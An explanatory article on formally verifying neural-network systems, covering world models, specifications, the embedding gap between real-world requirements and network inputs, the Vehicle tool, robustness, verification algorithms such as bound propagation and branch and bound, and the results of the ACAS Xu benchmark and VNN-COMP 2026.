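# Knowledge representation and the verification of neural systems' behaviour in the world

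## What it takes to check an AI system's behaviour

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. Engineers developed it for computer hardware and ordinary software, where it has had considerable success. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware). Its developers checked it against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

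*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property the system should have. A program called a verifier then answers yes or no to whether the system has that property. An operating-system kernel's environment is a computer, whose workings engineers know. A self-driving car acts among pedestrians, weather and other drivers, which its designers understand only in part. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* calls this perhaps the most salient difference between verifying traditional software and verifying AI systems.

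Neural networks are harder to check because they store what they have learned as numbers, and nobody gave those numbers individual meanings. For example, a network has no entry for "pedestrian" to which the requirement "stop for pedestrians" could refer. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026) describes requirements on systems that learn, and on deep neural networks in particular, as "notoriously difficult to check".

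### Knowledge as symbols and knowledge as numbers

A knowledge representation is a way of putting facts about the world into a form that a program can reason with. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, distinguish five roles that it plays. Most fundamentally, it is a surrogate, something inside the program that stands in for something outside it. For example, a program that plans the assembly of a bicycle reasons about descriptions of wheels and chains before anyone assembles the real parts. A representation also commits its users to one way of seeing the world, carries a partial theory of good reasoning, makes some computations more efficient than others, and gives people a language for expressing what they know.

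Any surrogate has a semantics, which is what it stands for, and a fidelity, which is how closely it matches the original. For Davis and colleagues, semantics separates a representation from a mere data structure. A graph of nodes and arrows may contain loops, but if the arrows mean "is a parent of", a loop is an error, because nobody is their own ancestor. A checker can test the graph for this error only because the arrows have a meaning.

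Symbolic knowledge consists of discrete expressions with stated meanings, such as rules, facts or program code. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, explains that science and law rely on it because many people can access knowledge written down as rules, different people can reliably check whether a conclusion follows from the rules, and applying them takes little experience of the subject.

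Smolensky was interested in the alternative, which he named the subsymbolic paradigm. A subsymbolic system, most notably a neural network, consists of many simple units. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of its neighbours. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, hold the system's knowledge. Smolensky hypothesised that a concept such as "train" corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. A description of the system in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise, and only a description in terms of units is exact.

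Smolensky proposed this as a hypothesis about human intuition and said that he was formulating it rather than arguing for it. It does not settle how much a modern trained network holds in readable form, but it does explain why verifying a network's code is not enough to verify its behaviour in the world. The symbols in that code stand for activations and weights, so a proof that the program multiplies its matrices correctly is a proof about arithmetic and does not show how the system will behave around pedestrians.

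Engineers accept this drawback because written rules have a serious weakness. Smolensky reported that AI systems built from them seemed too brittle to model real expertise, and that writing rules for domains such as common sense looked impractical. More recently, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) write in *GURU*, a paper about their own company's system, that people can verify symbolic systems against their stated rules but that these systems break down when the world departs from what the rules anticipate. Learned systems can handle messy data but do not reliably follow hard rules.

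### The parts of a check

In a simple example, a road crosses a railway, and a gate must be down whenever a train is near. Every ten seconds a trackside sensor reports the distance to the nearest train that has not yet cleared the crossing, up to a limit of 2,000 metres. A train within 200 metres counts as near, one between 200 and 1,000 metres as approaching, and anything beyond that as far. After each reading the controller orders the gate up or down. The state of this world is the train's distance class together with the gate's position, so there are six states, of which "near, gate up" is forbidden.

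A *world model* is a description of which states may follow from a given state and action. The term is also used more loosely, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Researchers apply it to learned simulators and video generators, and some hold that a system that only chooses actions contains an implicit world model. The gate's world model is written out and needs only two statements. No train passes from far to near between two readings, and the gate reaches the ordered position by the next reading. The model allows any behaviour consistent with these statements.

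A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Zhu defines it as a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability distribution over actions; a policy that always picks the same action in the same situation is a special case. A *specification* is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. *Verification* then means showing that every behaviour of the policy and the world model together satisfies the specification. With π for the policy, M for the world model and φ for the specification:

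> for every run s₀, s₁, s₂, … that π and M together allow, the run satisfies φ.

A run is a sequence of states, one for each reading. In his lecture slides, Seshia poses the same question as whether S ∥ E satisfies φ, where S ∥ E is the system S running alongside its environment E and φ is the specification. A "yes" may come with a proof, and a "no" with a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the specification.

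Some systems cannot meet a requirement on every run. Suppose that the gate's motor ignores one order in 10,000, at random. The world model then has to attach probabilities to what follows, and the claim becomes

> P(the run satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable probability of a violation. The gate meets this bound with ε = 0.0001 for the passage of a single train. Over 10,000 trains the chance of at least one failure can reach 63 per cent, so a probabilistic specification has to name the period that it covers.

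Specifications about runs need a way to express time, and temporal logic provides one. "Always p", written □p, means that p holds in every state of the run. "Eventually p", written ◇p, means that p holds in the present state or a later one. The safety requirement for the gate is □(near → down), which means that at every reading, if a train is near, the gate is down. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2021) gives a similar example from software, a concurrent program that must never deadlock, meaning that its parts must never end up waiting for one another forever. With a proof, every user of the program can be sure that this will not happen.

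A gate that stays down forever satisfies the safety requirement, so "always" is not enough. Drivers also need the gate to open eventually whenever the train is far, which is written □(far → ◇up).

### The gate under three rules, and under a network

The written policy has three rules: raise the gate if the train is far, lower it if the train is approaching, and lower it if the train is near. The check has one case for each rule and assumes that no train is near at the start.

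| Train now | Order | What the world model allows at the next reading | Can "near, gate up" follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Raise | Train far or approaching | No, the train is not near |
| Approaching | Lower | Train anywhere, gate down | No, the gate is down |
| Near | Lower | Train anywhere, gate down | No, the gate is down |

No case leads to the forbidden state, so no run of any length reaches it. The opening requirement also holds, because whenever the train is far, the gate is up at the next reading. A stronger requirement, that the gate open again and again whatever happens (□◇up), fails because a train could break down on the crossing and stay there.

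Now a small neural network takes over. It receives the distance divided by 2,000, a number x between 0 and 1, and computes

> h₁ = max(0, 1.2 − 2x)
> h₂ = max(0, 4x − 1)
> y = h₁ − 0.2h₂.

The gate goes down if y is zero or more and goes up otherwise. The network gives the same order as the rules at every distance, but no part of it corresponds to "approaching". The unit h₁ is active for trains closer than 1,200 metres, and h₂ for trains farther away than 500 metres. The rules change their order at 1,000 metres, a boundary that appears in neither unit and arises only when the last line combines them. This is a very small example of Smolensky's point.

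To repeat the check, an engineer needs the same world model and three things that the rules did not require. The first is the definition of x as distance divided by 2,000, which is in the code that prepares the input, outside the network. The second is the requirement restated in the network's terms, which is that y must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 0.5. Researchers use the term "embedding gap" for the missing link between a requirement in metres and a proof about x and y. The third is an argument that covers infinitely many values of x, which is short in this case. Up to x = 0.25, the unit h₂ is inactive and y = 1.2 − 2x, which is at least 0.7. From there to x = 0.5, both units are active and y = 1.4 − 2.8x, which falls to exactly 0 at the boundary. The network therefore lowers the gate whenever a train is approaching or near, and the table applies again.

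The proof was possible because someone knew what x meant. If the controller used a camera, its input would be thousands of pixel values, and no simple formula would convert those to a distance in metres.

An engineer short of time might instead try a thousand distances and look at the resulting orders. This kind of testing includes the simulation that Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe as a search for disturbances that make a system violate its specification. Testing can show that a failure exists, whereas verification can show that none exists within the world model, because it covers every behaviour the model allows.

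A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property true, and *complete* if, given enough time, it decides every property it accepts as input. A program that tried a thousand distances and then announced a proof would be unsound, because the network might fail at a distance between those it tried. Always answering "unknown" would make a program sound but useless. Practical verifiers often give up some completeness to keep soundness, because a wrong "yes" does more harm than an "unknown".

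### Intelligence without a description of the world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Intelligence without representation* (1991), disputed that an intelligent machine needs a surrogate for the world. Perception and movement took far longer to evolve than reasoning, he argued, which suggests that they are the hard part. AI researchers had let their programs reason over tidy descriptions prepared by hand, and so had done the difficult work of abstraction themselves. Brooks built robots out of layers that each connected sensing directly to action, with no central model linking them. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and another made it explore. When such a robot needs a fact about its surroundings, it senses them again, using the world itself as its model.

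Critics often took Brooks to be rejecting all representation. He called that reading invalid in a later passage, quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*. He rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but allowed partial models of the world. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity can happen without reasoning or thought, but held that perception, learning and control still require representations.

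Even if Brooks was right that a robot can act without carrying a description of the world, whoever verifies its behaviour still needs one. Suppose that a crossing has a switch on the rail, wired straight to the gate motor. It may work for decades, but nothing in it represents a train or the aim of keeping cars off the track, so a requirement about trains doesn't refer to anything in the device. To prove that the crossing meets the requirement, an engineer must write down separately what presses the switch, how far up the line it sits and how fast trains run. Developers of trained networks are often in the same position. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) observes that most approaches in AI aim to do without any model, while most formal methods require one.

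### How a guarantee fails

A guarantee can fail because the world model is wrong, because the specification is wrong, or because nobody can finish the check.

The gate proof above has a fault of the first kind. Suppose a train is travelling at 60 metres per second, about 216 kilometres an hour. One reading puts it at 1,001 metres, which counts as far, and the next at 401 metres, which counts as approaching, so the controller orders the gate down. The train comes within 200 metres a little over three seconds later, but the motor may need ten seconds to lower the gate. The world model describes the crossing only at the moments of the readings, so the proof does not cover the seconds in between. Every step of the proof is correct, but a car can still be on the track. Davis and colleagues drew the general conclusion that every description of the natural world leaves something out, and that sound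 inference ensures only that the inference is not the source of the error. The crossing is easy to fix with a speed limit of 40 metres per second. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* reports that for a robot that has to touch a person, it is difficult even to define safety mathematically or to design a network that approximates the dynamics. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI have the same problem, because they would rest the safety of far more capable systems on proofs of this sort.

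A specification can be wrong even when the model is right. The gate's two requirements do not mention a car that is already on the track when the gate comes down, so a controller that traps the car satisfies both. In other cases, nobody knows how to write the specification. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, describes formally specifying perception components as extremely difficult, if not impossible. The toolkit therefore uses a requirement for the whole system, such as the car together with its surroundings, and analyses the perception component as part of that system.

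Even with a good model and a good specification, verification may take too much computation. One crossing has six states, so ten crossings on the same line have about 60 million combinations. In a network like the one above, each extra unit can be active or inactive, which can double the number of cases. According to *Sciduction* (2012), computational hardness and the amount of human input that some proofs need still hold verification back on certain problems, despite decades of progress. A verifier that runs out of time returns neither a proof nor a counterexample, which leaves the developer with only test results.

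## Requirements about the world and the numbers inside a network

Network verifiers, also called solvers, are programs that check neural networks by answering queries about their inputs and outputs. VNN-LIB is the standard format for these queries, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines its grammar. A query declares the network's inputs and outputs as arrays of numbers, then lists conditions on them using arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". It can require the third input to be at most 0.5, but it cannot express that this input is a distance in metres. Version 2.0 also lets a query refer to layers inside the network, again only as arrays of numbers.

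A requirement about metres or pedestrians therefore needs translating before a verifier can use it. The translation took one line for the gate network, but in general it needs its own proof.

### From the network to the system

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that contains a network as s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where ∘ joins functions and the rightmost acts first. The embedding e turns meaningful quantities, such as a distance in metres, into the numbers that the network f takes as input. The unembedding u turns the network's output back into something meaningful, such as an order to a motor. The rest of the system is s, which can include a model of the physical surroundings. At the crossing, e divides by 2,000, f computes y, u converts y into "up" or "down", and s is the gate and its trains. Engineers add an embedding because networks work only on continuous numbers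 and learn best when those numbers fall within a standard range.

The proof uses three properties. Ψ is the requirement on the whole system, for example that a car stays on the road. Φ is a requirement on the controller, still in real-world quantities. Ξ is a requirement on the bare network, in terms of its own inputs and outputs. Three lemmas connect them:

> 1. For every controller h, if Φ(h) then Ψ(s(h)).
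> 2. For every network g, if Ξ(g) then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).
> 3. Ξ(f).

Lemma 3 establishes Ξ for the actual network. Lemma 2 then gives Φ for the network with its conversions, and lemma 1 gives Ψ for the system. Lemma 1 holds for any controller that satisfies Φ, so engineers can retrain the network without proving lemma 1 again.

Good tools exist for Lemmas 1 and 3. Lemma 1 suits an interactive theorem prover, in which a person writes a proof and the software checks every step. Lemma 3 suits network verifiers, which Daggitt and colleagues say can handle up to millions of neurons. The largest network that anyone had verified purely inside an interactive prover had a few hundred neurons.

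Both kinds of tool fail at lemma 2. Network verifiers cannot handle arbitrary computation in e and u, or discrete quantities. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a yes-or-no input, which the embedding stores as 0 or 1. A query can require the input to equal 0 or 1 exactly, but each such "or" makes the search require much more computation. The usual shortcut is to allow every value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a failure at 0.97, a value that no real input produces.

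An interactive prover can express the conversions, but a person would have to write out Ξ and reason about it. Ξ concerns numbers without units, and it grows with the network's input, which may have tens of thousands of values. Daggitt and colleagues coined the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for proving lemma 2.

### A car in a cross-wind

The example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line, with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. At each step the controller receives the current and previous readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The requirement Ψ is that the car never leaves the road.

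Let p be the car's position, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed, r the sensor reading and c the controller's output. With n for the sensor error and d for the change in the wind, the model is

> wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + dₜ₊₁
> pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ + wₜ₊₁
> rₜ = pₜ + nₜ
> vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + cₜ.

Substituting the first and last lines into the second gives pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ₋₁ + wₜ + cₜ + dₜ₊₁. The sum vₜ₋₁ + wₜ is the distance that the car moved in the previous step, pₜ − pₜ₋₁, so

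> pₜ₊₁ = 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + cₜ + dₜ₊₁.

The controller does not need to measure the wind, because two successive positions already show its effect. The controller has only readings, however, and replacing each position by the reading minus its error gives

> pₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁) − 2nₜ + nₜ₋₁ + dₜ₊₁.

The terms outside the brackets are beyond the controller's influence. At worst they add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75 metres. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, which leaves 1.25 metres for the term in brackets. While the car is on the road, no reading can exceed 3.25 metres in either direction, so the controller has to behave well only within that range. This gives Φ:

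> if |rₜ| ≤ 3.25 and |rₜ₋₁| ≤ 3.25, then |cₜ + 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁| < 1.25.

Suppose the previous reading was 0.6 metres and the current one is 1.0. A car that kept drifting at that rate would reach 1.4 metres, so the controller must output a value between −2.65 and −0.15.

Lemma 1 follows by induction, a method of proof that extends a fact from each step to the next. If the car is on the road at two successive steps, then both readings are within 3.25 metres, so Φ applies and the car is still on the road one step later. A car that starts at rest on the centre line in still air therefore stays on the road however long it runs.

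For lemma 2, the embedding maps readings between −4 and 4 metres to numbers between 0 and 1:

> x₀ = (rₜ + 4)/8,  x₁ = (rₜ₋₁ + 4)/8.

The unembedding leaves the output alone, so c is simply the network's output y. The limits on the readings become (−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375 and (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625. Solving for the readings gives rₜ = 8x₀ − 4 and rₜ₋₁ = 8x₁ − 4, so 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ equals 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. The condition on the output is then

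> 2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25.

A verifier searches for counterexamples, so it needs the opposite of this condition. The output can fail by being too low or too high, which makes two queries:

> **Query 1.** Find x₀ and x₁, each between 0.09375 and 0.90625, with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75.
> **Query 2.** Find x₀ and x₁, each between 0.09375 and 0.90625, with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25.

If the verifier shows that neither query has a solution, the network satisfies Ξ and the car stays on the road.

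Neither query mentions metres, a road, a sensor or the wind. An engineer who saw only the queries could not tell that they concern a car, or notice if they concerned the wrong one. Suppose someone fits a sensor with a longer range and changes the scaling to cover −5 to 5 metres. A car 3 metres from the centre now produces an input of 0.8, which used to stand for 2.4 metres. Both queries still have no solution, but lemma 2 no longer holds and the car may leave the road. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a network is verified outside the environment that runs it, a guarantee can depend on unstated conventions, including how the input is prepared.

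### What Vehicle does and what it leaves to the user

Daggitt and colleagues built a tool, also called Vehicle, to close the embedding gap. The user writes Φ once, in metres, and supplies the embedding formula. Vehicle then generates the two queries, sends them to the verifier Marabou, and converts any counterexample back into sensor readings. It also exports the result to Agda, an interactive prover, where the user can combine it with lemma 1. Vehicle stores a hash of the network file with the result, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without checking it again.

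Vehicle produces a loss function from the same specification. The loss measures how far the network is from satisfying Φ, and training tries to reduce it. Networks often do not learn properties like Φ from data alone. Training with this loss makes the network more likely to satisfy Φ but does not guarantee it, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

The hard part of the translation is the step that expressed rₜ as 8x₀ − 4. VNN-LIB queries may contain only the network's own inputs and outputs, so the tool has to rewrite every quantity the user named in terms of those. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes how it does this. The textbook method for solving linear equations takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, which is about 480 million for a 784-pixel image.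 The paper's algorithm solves for a whole array at once wherever it can, and in tests on two common kinds of requirement its running time grew only in proportion to the input size. It turned ten requirements for an aircraft collision-avoidance network into 42 queries in about half a second.

The method works only if the algebra software can invert the embedding. It also excludes requirements that mix "for every" with "there is", such as "for every current reading there is a previous reading at which the network steers left", because verifiers cannot handle them. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) instead describes building part of the specification into a new network. The car's scaling could become an extra first layer, so the query could use metres directly. How much of a specification to move into the network is still open.

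The user of Vehicle has to supply the rest of the argument by modelling the car and the wind, finding the number 1.25, proving lemma 1 and making sure that the stated embedding matches the one in the car. Daggitt and colleagues point out that the tool cannot verify anything that Marabou could not. They proved in Agda that the translations for training and for verification are correct, but they have not proved this for the export to interactive provers. The tool also treats the network's numbers as exact. Real networks round them, so a proof about exact numbers can fail for the rounded version.

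They call the car a toy scenario. The formula c = rₜ₋₁ − 2rₜ makes the bracketed term exactly zero, so this car does not need a network. A real controller would also have to reach destinations and avoid obstacles, and the margin of 1.25 metres would give it the freedom to do so.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) later extended the method in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. They connected Vehicle to four interactive provers and proved the car safe in each. In one, they also used a continuous-time model to prove the safety of a medical device with a neural controller. The proofs rely on Vehicle's translation, and a mismatch between Vehicle's language and the prover's could make a proof wrong, but the researchers argue that the risk is low because Vehicle's language is small.

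### When the input is an image

The car's sensor measures distance, so the embedding e can be written as a formula. For a requirement about pedestrians that relies on a camera, e would have to map every possible street scene to the image the camera would produce, including the effects of clothing, rain, shadows and dirt on the lens. Nobody can write that function down, so there is no formula to invert and lemma 2 cannot be stated. Some researchers train a generative model to simulate the camera, but their proofs then depend on how accurately the model reproduces the camera's images.

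Specifying which inputs the requirement should cover is just as hard. Most possible arrays of pixels look like static, and a proof should not fail because of how a network behaves on static. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the inputs that a network will receive in use have no precise mathematical definition in most cases. The usual substitute is a small region around each training image.

This substitute leads to a property called robustness, which requires that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. For a reference image x̂ and small constants ε and δ, the network f is robust around x̂ if

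> for every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖ ‖ measures the distance between two arrays of numbers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes robustness to deliberately chosen changes as the property that verification tools have studied most. The measure of distance is often the largest change to any single pixel, as in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026).

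Robustness is useful because tiny changes to an image can make a network miss a pedestrian. Verifiers can check it because it concerns only pixels and outputs, but for the same reason it is not a requirement about pedestrians. If a pedestrian in a dark coat takes one step to the left, some pixels change from dark coat to bright pavement. This change is far larger than ε, so a proof of robustness around the first image does not cover the second. Robustness also does not require the output to be correct, since a network that always outputs "clear road" is robust around every image.

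Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Vehicle, is not easily applied to vision or language, which lack clear criteria of correctness.

### Why the inside of the network does not help

If the pixels have no usable meaning, an engineer might look for a part of the network that represents pedestrians and state the requirement about that part. The obstacle is distributed representation, Smolensky's idea that each concept is spread over many units and shares them with other concepts. A made-up network layer with three units shows the effect:

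| In front of the car | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a pedestrian activates units A and B, a cyclist activates B and C, and a dog activates A and C, each to a value of 1. No unit is active only for pedestrians, but (A + B − C)/2 still distinguishes them, since it equals 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for a cyclist or a dog. This fails if no unit can go above 1 and two of the three appear together. All the units then equal 1, and the formula gives 0.5 whether or not one of the two is a pedestrian.

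Proofs about ordinary software rely on the parts having meanings. Suppose one function reports the distance to the nearest pedestrian to within a metre, and another brakes whenever the reported distance is below 31 metres. An engineer can prove each statement separately and conclude that the car brakes for every pedestrian closer than 30 metres. If a colleague rewrites the first function, the engineer has to redo only that function's proof.

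An engineer can also split a network in two between layers without changing its output. But a modular proof needs a statement about what the first half passes to the second. In the example, "unit B is active exactly when there is a pedestrian" is false, and the formula with all three units fails when two road users appear together. A real network has thousands of units or more, and nobody has a table of their patterns. Without such a statement, the verifier has to treat the network as a single block, so large networks take a lot of computation to check.

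Daggitt and colleagues (2026) write that a network "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition". Their evidence is a general account of how networks store knowledge, which does not support so strong a claim. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern of activity that follows a concept closely, but a lemma has to hold for every input it covers, so a pattern that matches pedestrians in nearly all test images is not enough. Daggitt and colleagues report no practical case in which a proof needed to refer to the network's internals. They suggest that if one arose, the network could probably be split into parts with their own specifications.

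*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon et al., 2026) proposes designing systems from the start so that one component turns camera images into a structured description of objects and their relations, and the planning and control components work from that description. A requirement such as "stop for pedestrians" could then refer to objects in the description, and engineers could prove properties of the planning and control components separately. The proofs would still assume that the first component describes the scene correctly, for example that a "pedestrian" in the description corresponds to a person in the street.

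## Proving properties of a trained network

Once a requirement is in the network's own terms, a verifier has to show that no allowed input breaks it, or find one that does. A network with two units is enough to explain the main methods. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

> y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The gate network used the function max(0, z), called ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". A unit is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.

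### Intervals and cases

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same bounds, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the method bounds each unit separately, without using the fact that they share an input. The two units can't both output 1, since the first does so only when x₂ is 0 and the second only when x₂ is 1.

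Exact case splitting looks at every combination of active and inactive units. Within one combination the network is an ordinary linear formula:

| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Formula for y | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| 0 or more | 0 or less | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| 0 or less | 0 or more | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| 0 or less | 0 or less | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover all inputs, so y is at most 1. In larger networks, a linear program finds the entries in the last column by maximising a linear formula under linear conditions.

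Guy Katz and colleagues built Reluplex (2017) to avoid splitting until it is necessary. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. Each unit gets two variables, z for its input and h for its output, and at first the solver does not enforce the rule that h = ReLU(z). Suppose we want an input that makes y at least 1.2. The solver might find x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5, h₁ = 0.7 and h₂ = 0.5, which meets all the linear conditions. But z₁ is 0.5, so h₁ should be 0.5 too. Reluplex changes one of the two to match the other, repairs any linear condition that this breaks, and looks for the next mismatch. If the same unit keeps having mismatches, the solver splits on that unit and treats the active and inactive cases separately.

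A mixed-integer encoding hands the choice of cases to a general-purpose optimiser. It adds a variable d for each unit, which must be 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a unit whose z lies between −1 and 1, the conditions are

> h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ d,  h ≤ z + 1 − d.

When d = 1, the constraints force h to equal z, and when d = 0, they force h to be 0. The optimiser then searches for the largest y. The limits −1 and 1 came from the intervals, and tighter limits make the search easier.

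### Linear bounds, and branching where they fail

Such optimisers usually start by letting d take any value from 0 to 1. Adding the last two conditions then gives 2h ≤ z + 1, or h ≤ (z + 1)/2, which is a straight line lying above the ReLU curve. Linear bound propagation uses lines like this directly, without an optimiser. Applied to both units, the line gives

> y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5.

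This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 2 because the lines keep x₂ as a variable, and it cancels. A network with negative weights also needs lines below the curve, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works. The α-CROWN method adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound as much as it can.

Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. A bound of 1.5 leaves open whether y can exceed 1.

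Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting into cases only where the bounds are too loose. In the example, the verifier first splits on the first unit. If x₁ is at most x₂, that unit outputs 0, and the line for the second unit gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 1, so this branch is finished. If x₁ is at least x₂, the bound becomes (3x₁ − x₂)/2, which can still reach 1.5, so the verifier splits again on the second unit. The first two rows of the table then complete the proof, using three cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound can remove the need to check a very large number of cases.

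A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the square of inputs into 10,000 squares with sides of 0.01 and computes intervals for each, it proves that y is at most 1.01. Sides of length w give a bound of 1 + w, so the bound never reaches 1. Splitting on units does finish, because there are only finitely many combinations.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools run on graphics processors and combine linear bounds with branch and bound. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, adds a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small networks and units for larger ones.

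### How the number of cases grows

Two units have four combinations, 20 have about a million, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations never occur. A single layer of 20 units with two inputs, for example, divides the inputs into at most 211 regions. But the number of regions rises steeply with more inputs and layers, and a verifier still has to rule out the impossible combinations.

A unit that stays active, or stays inactive, for every allowed input needs no split. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how many units can switch, and that number can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more of its units can switch but its outputs stay the same. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT solved 94 of the 120 problems in the Relusplitter set, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

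No known method avoids exponential growth on every network, and there is reason to expect that none will, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

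A counterexample is quick to check because it takes only a single run of the network. The hardness follows from a translation of 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network with one such unit per clause can subtract the sum of the units' outputs from 1, and the result is 1 only if every clause is true.

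The inputs might be fractions, so the network needs a second output, which is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can determine whether any input produces a first output of 1 and a second output of 0 has solved the 3-SAT problem.

This result concerns the worst case and does not imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify. Edoardo Manino, of the University of Manchester, used this kind of encoding to build 100 test networks with up to 100 variables. Half of the networks had a solution. Four tools in the 2026 competition answered all 100 correctly.

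### ACAS Xu

Reluplex became known through ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The version that researchers verify uses 45 neural networks. Each network has five inputs, 300 units in six layers, and about 13,000 parameters (numbers set by training). It has one output for each of the five possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest output.

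Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The current test set applies four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

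ACAS Xu suited this kind of proof because its inputs were already physical quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. An engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of these five numbers, and the embedding only rescales them, as it did for the gate. The proofs concern one advisory at a time. They do not show that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart, because that depends on how the aircraft move, which the network does not describe.

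### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time earns nothing. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems scores 100, and they run every tool on rented machines of equal cost.

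The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples. It gave no correct answer for the other 209 problems, or 6.2 per cent. Almost a third of all the problems came from one set of very small text classifiers, all of which it solved. Without that set, the unsolved share is 9.1 per cent.

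| Problem set | Task | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| ViT | Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
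| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

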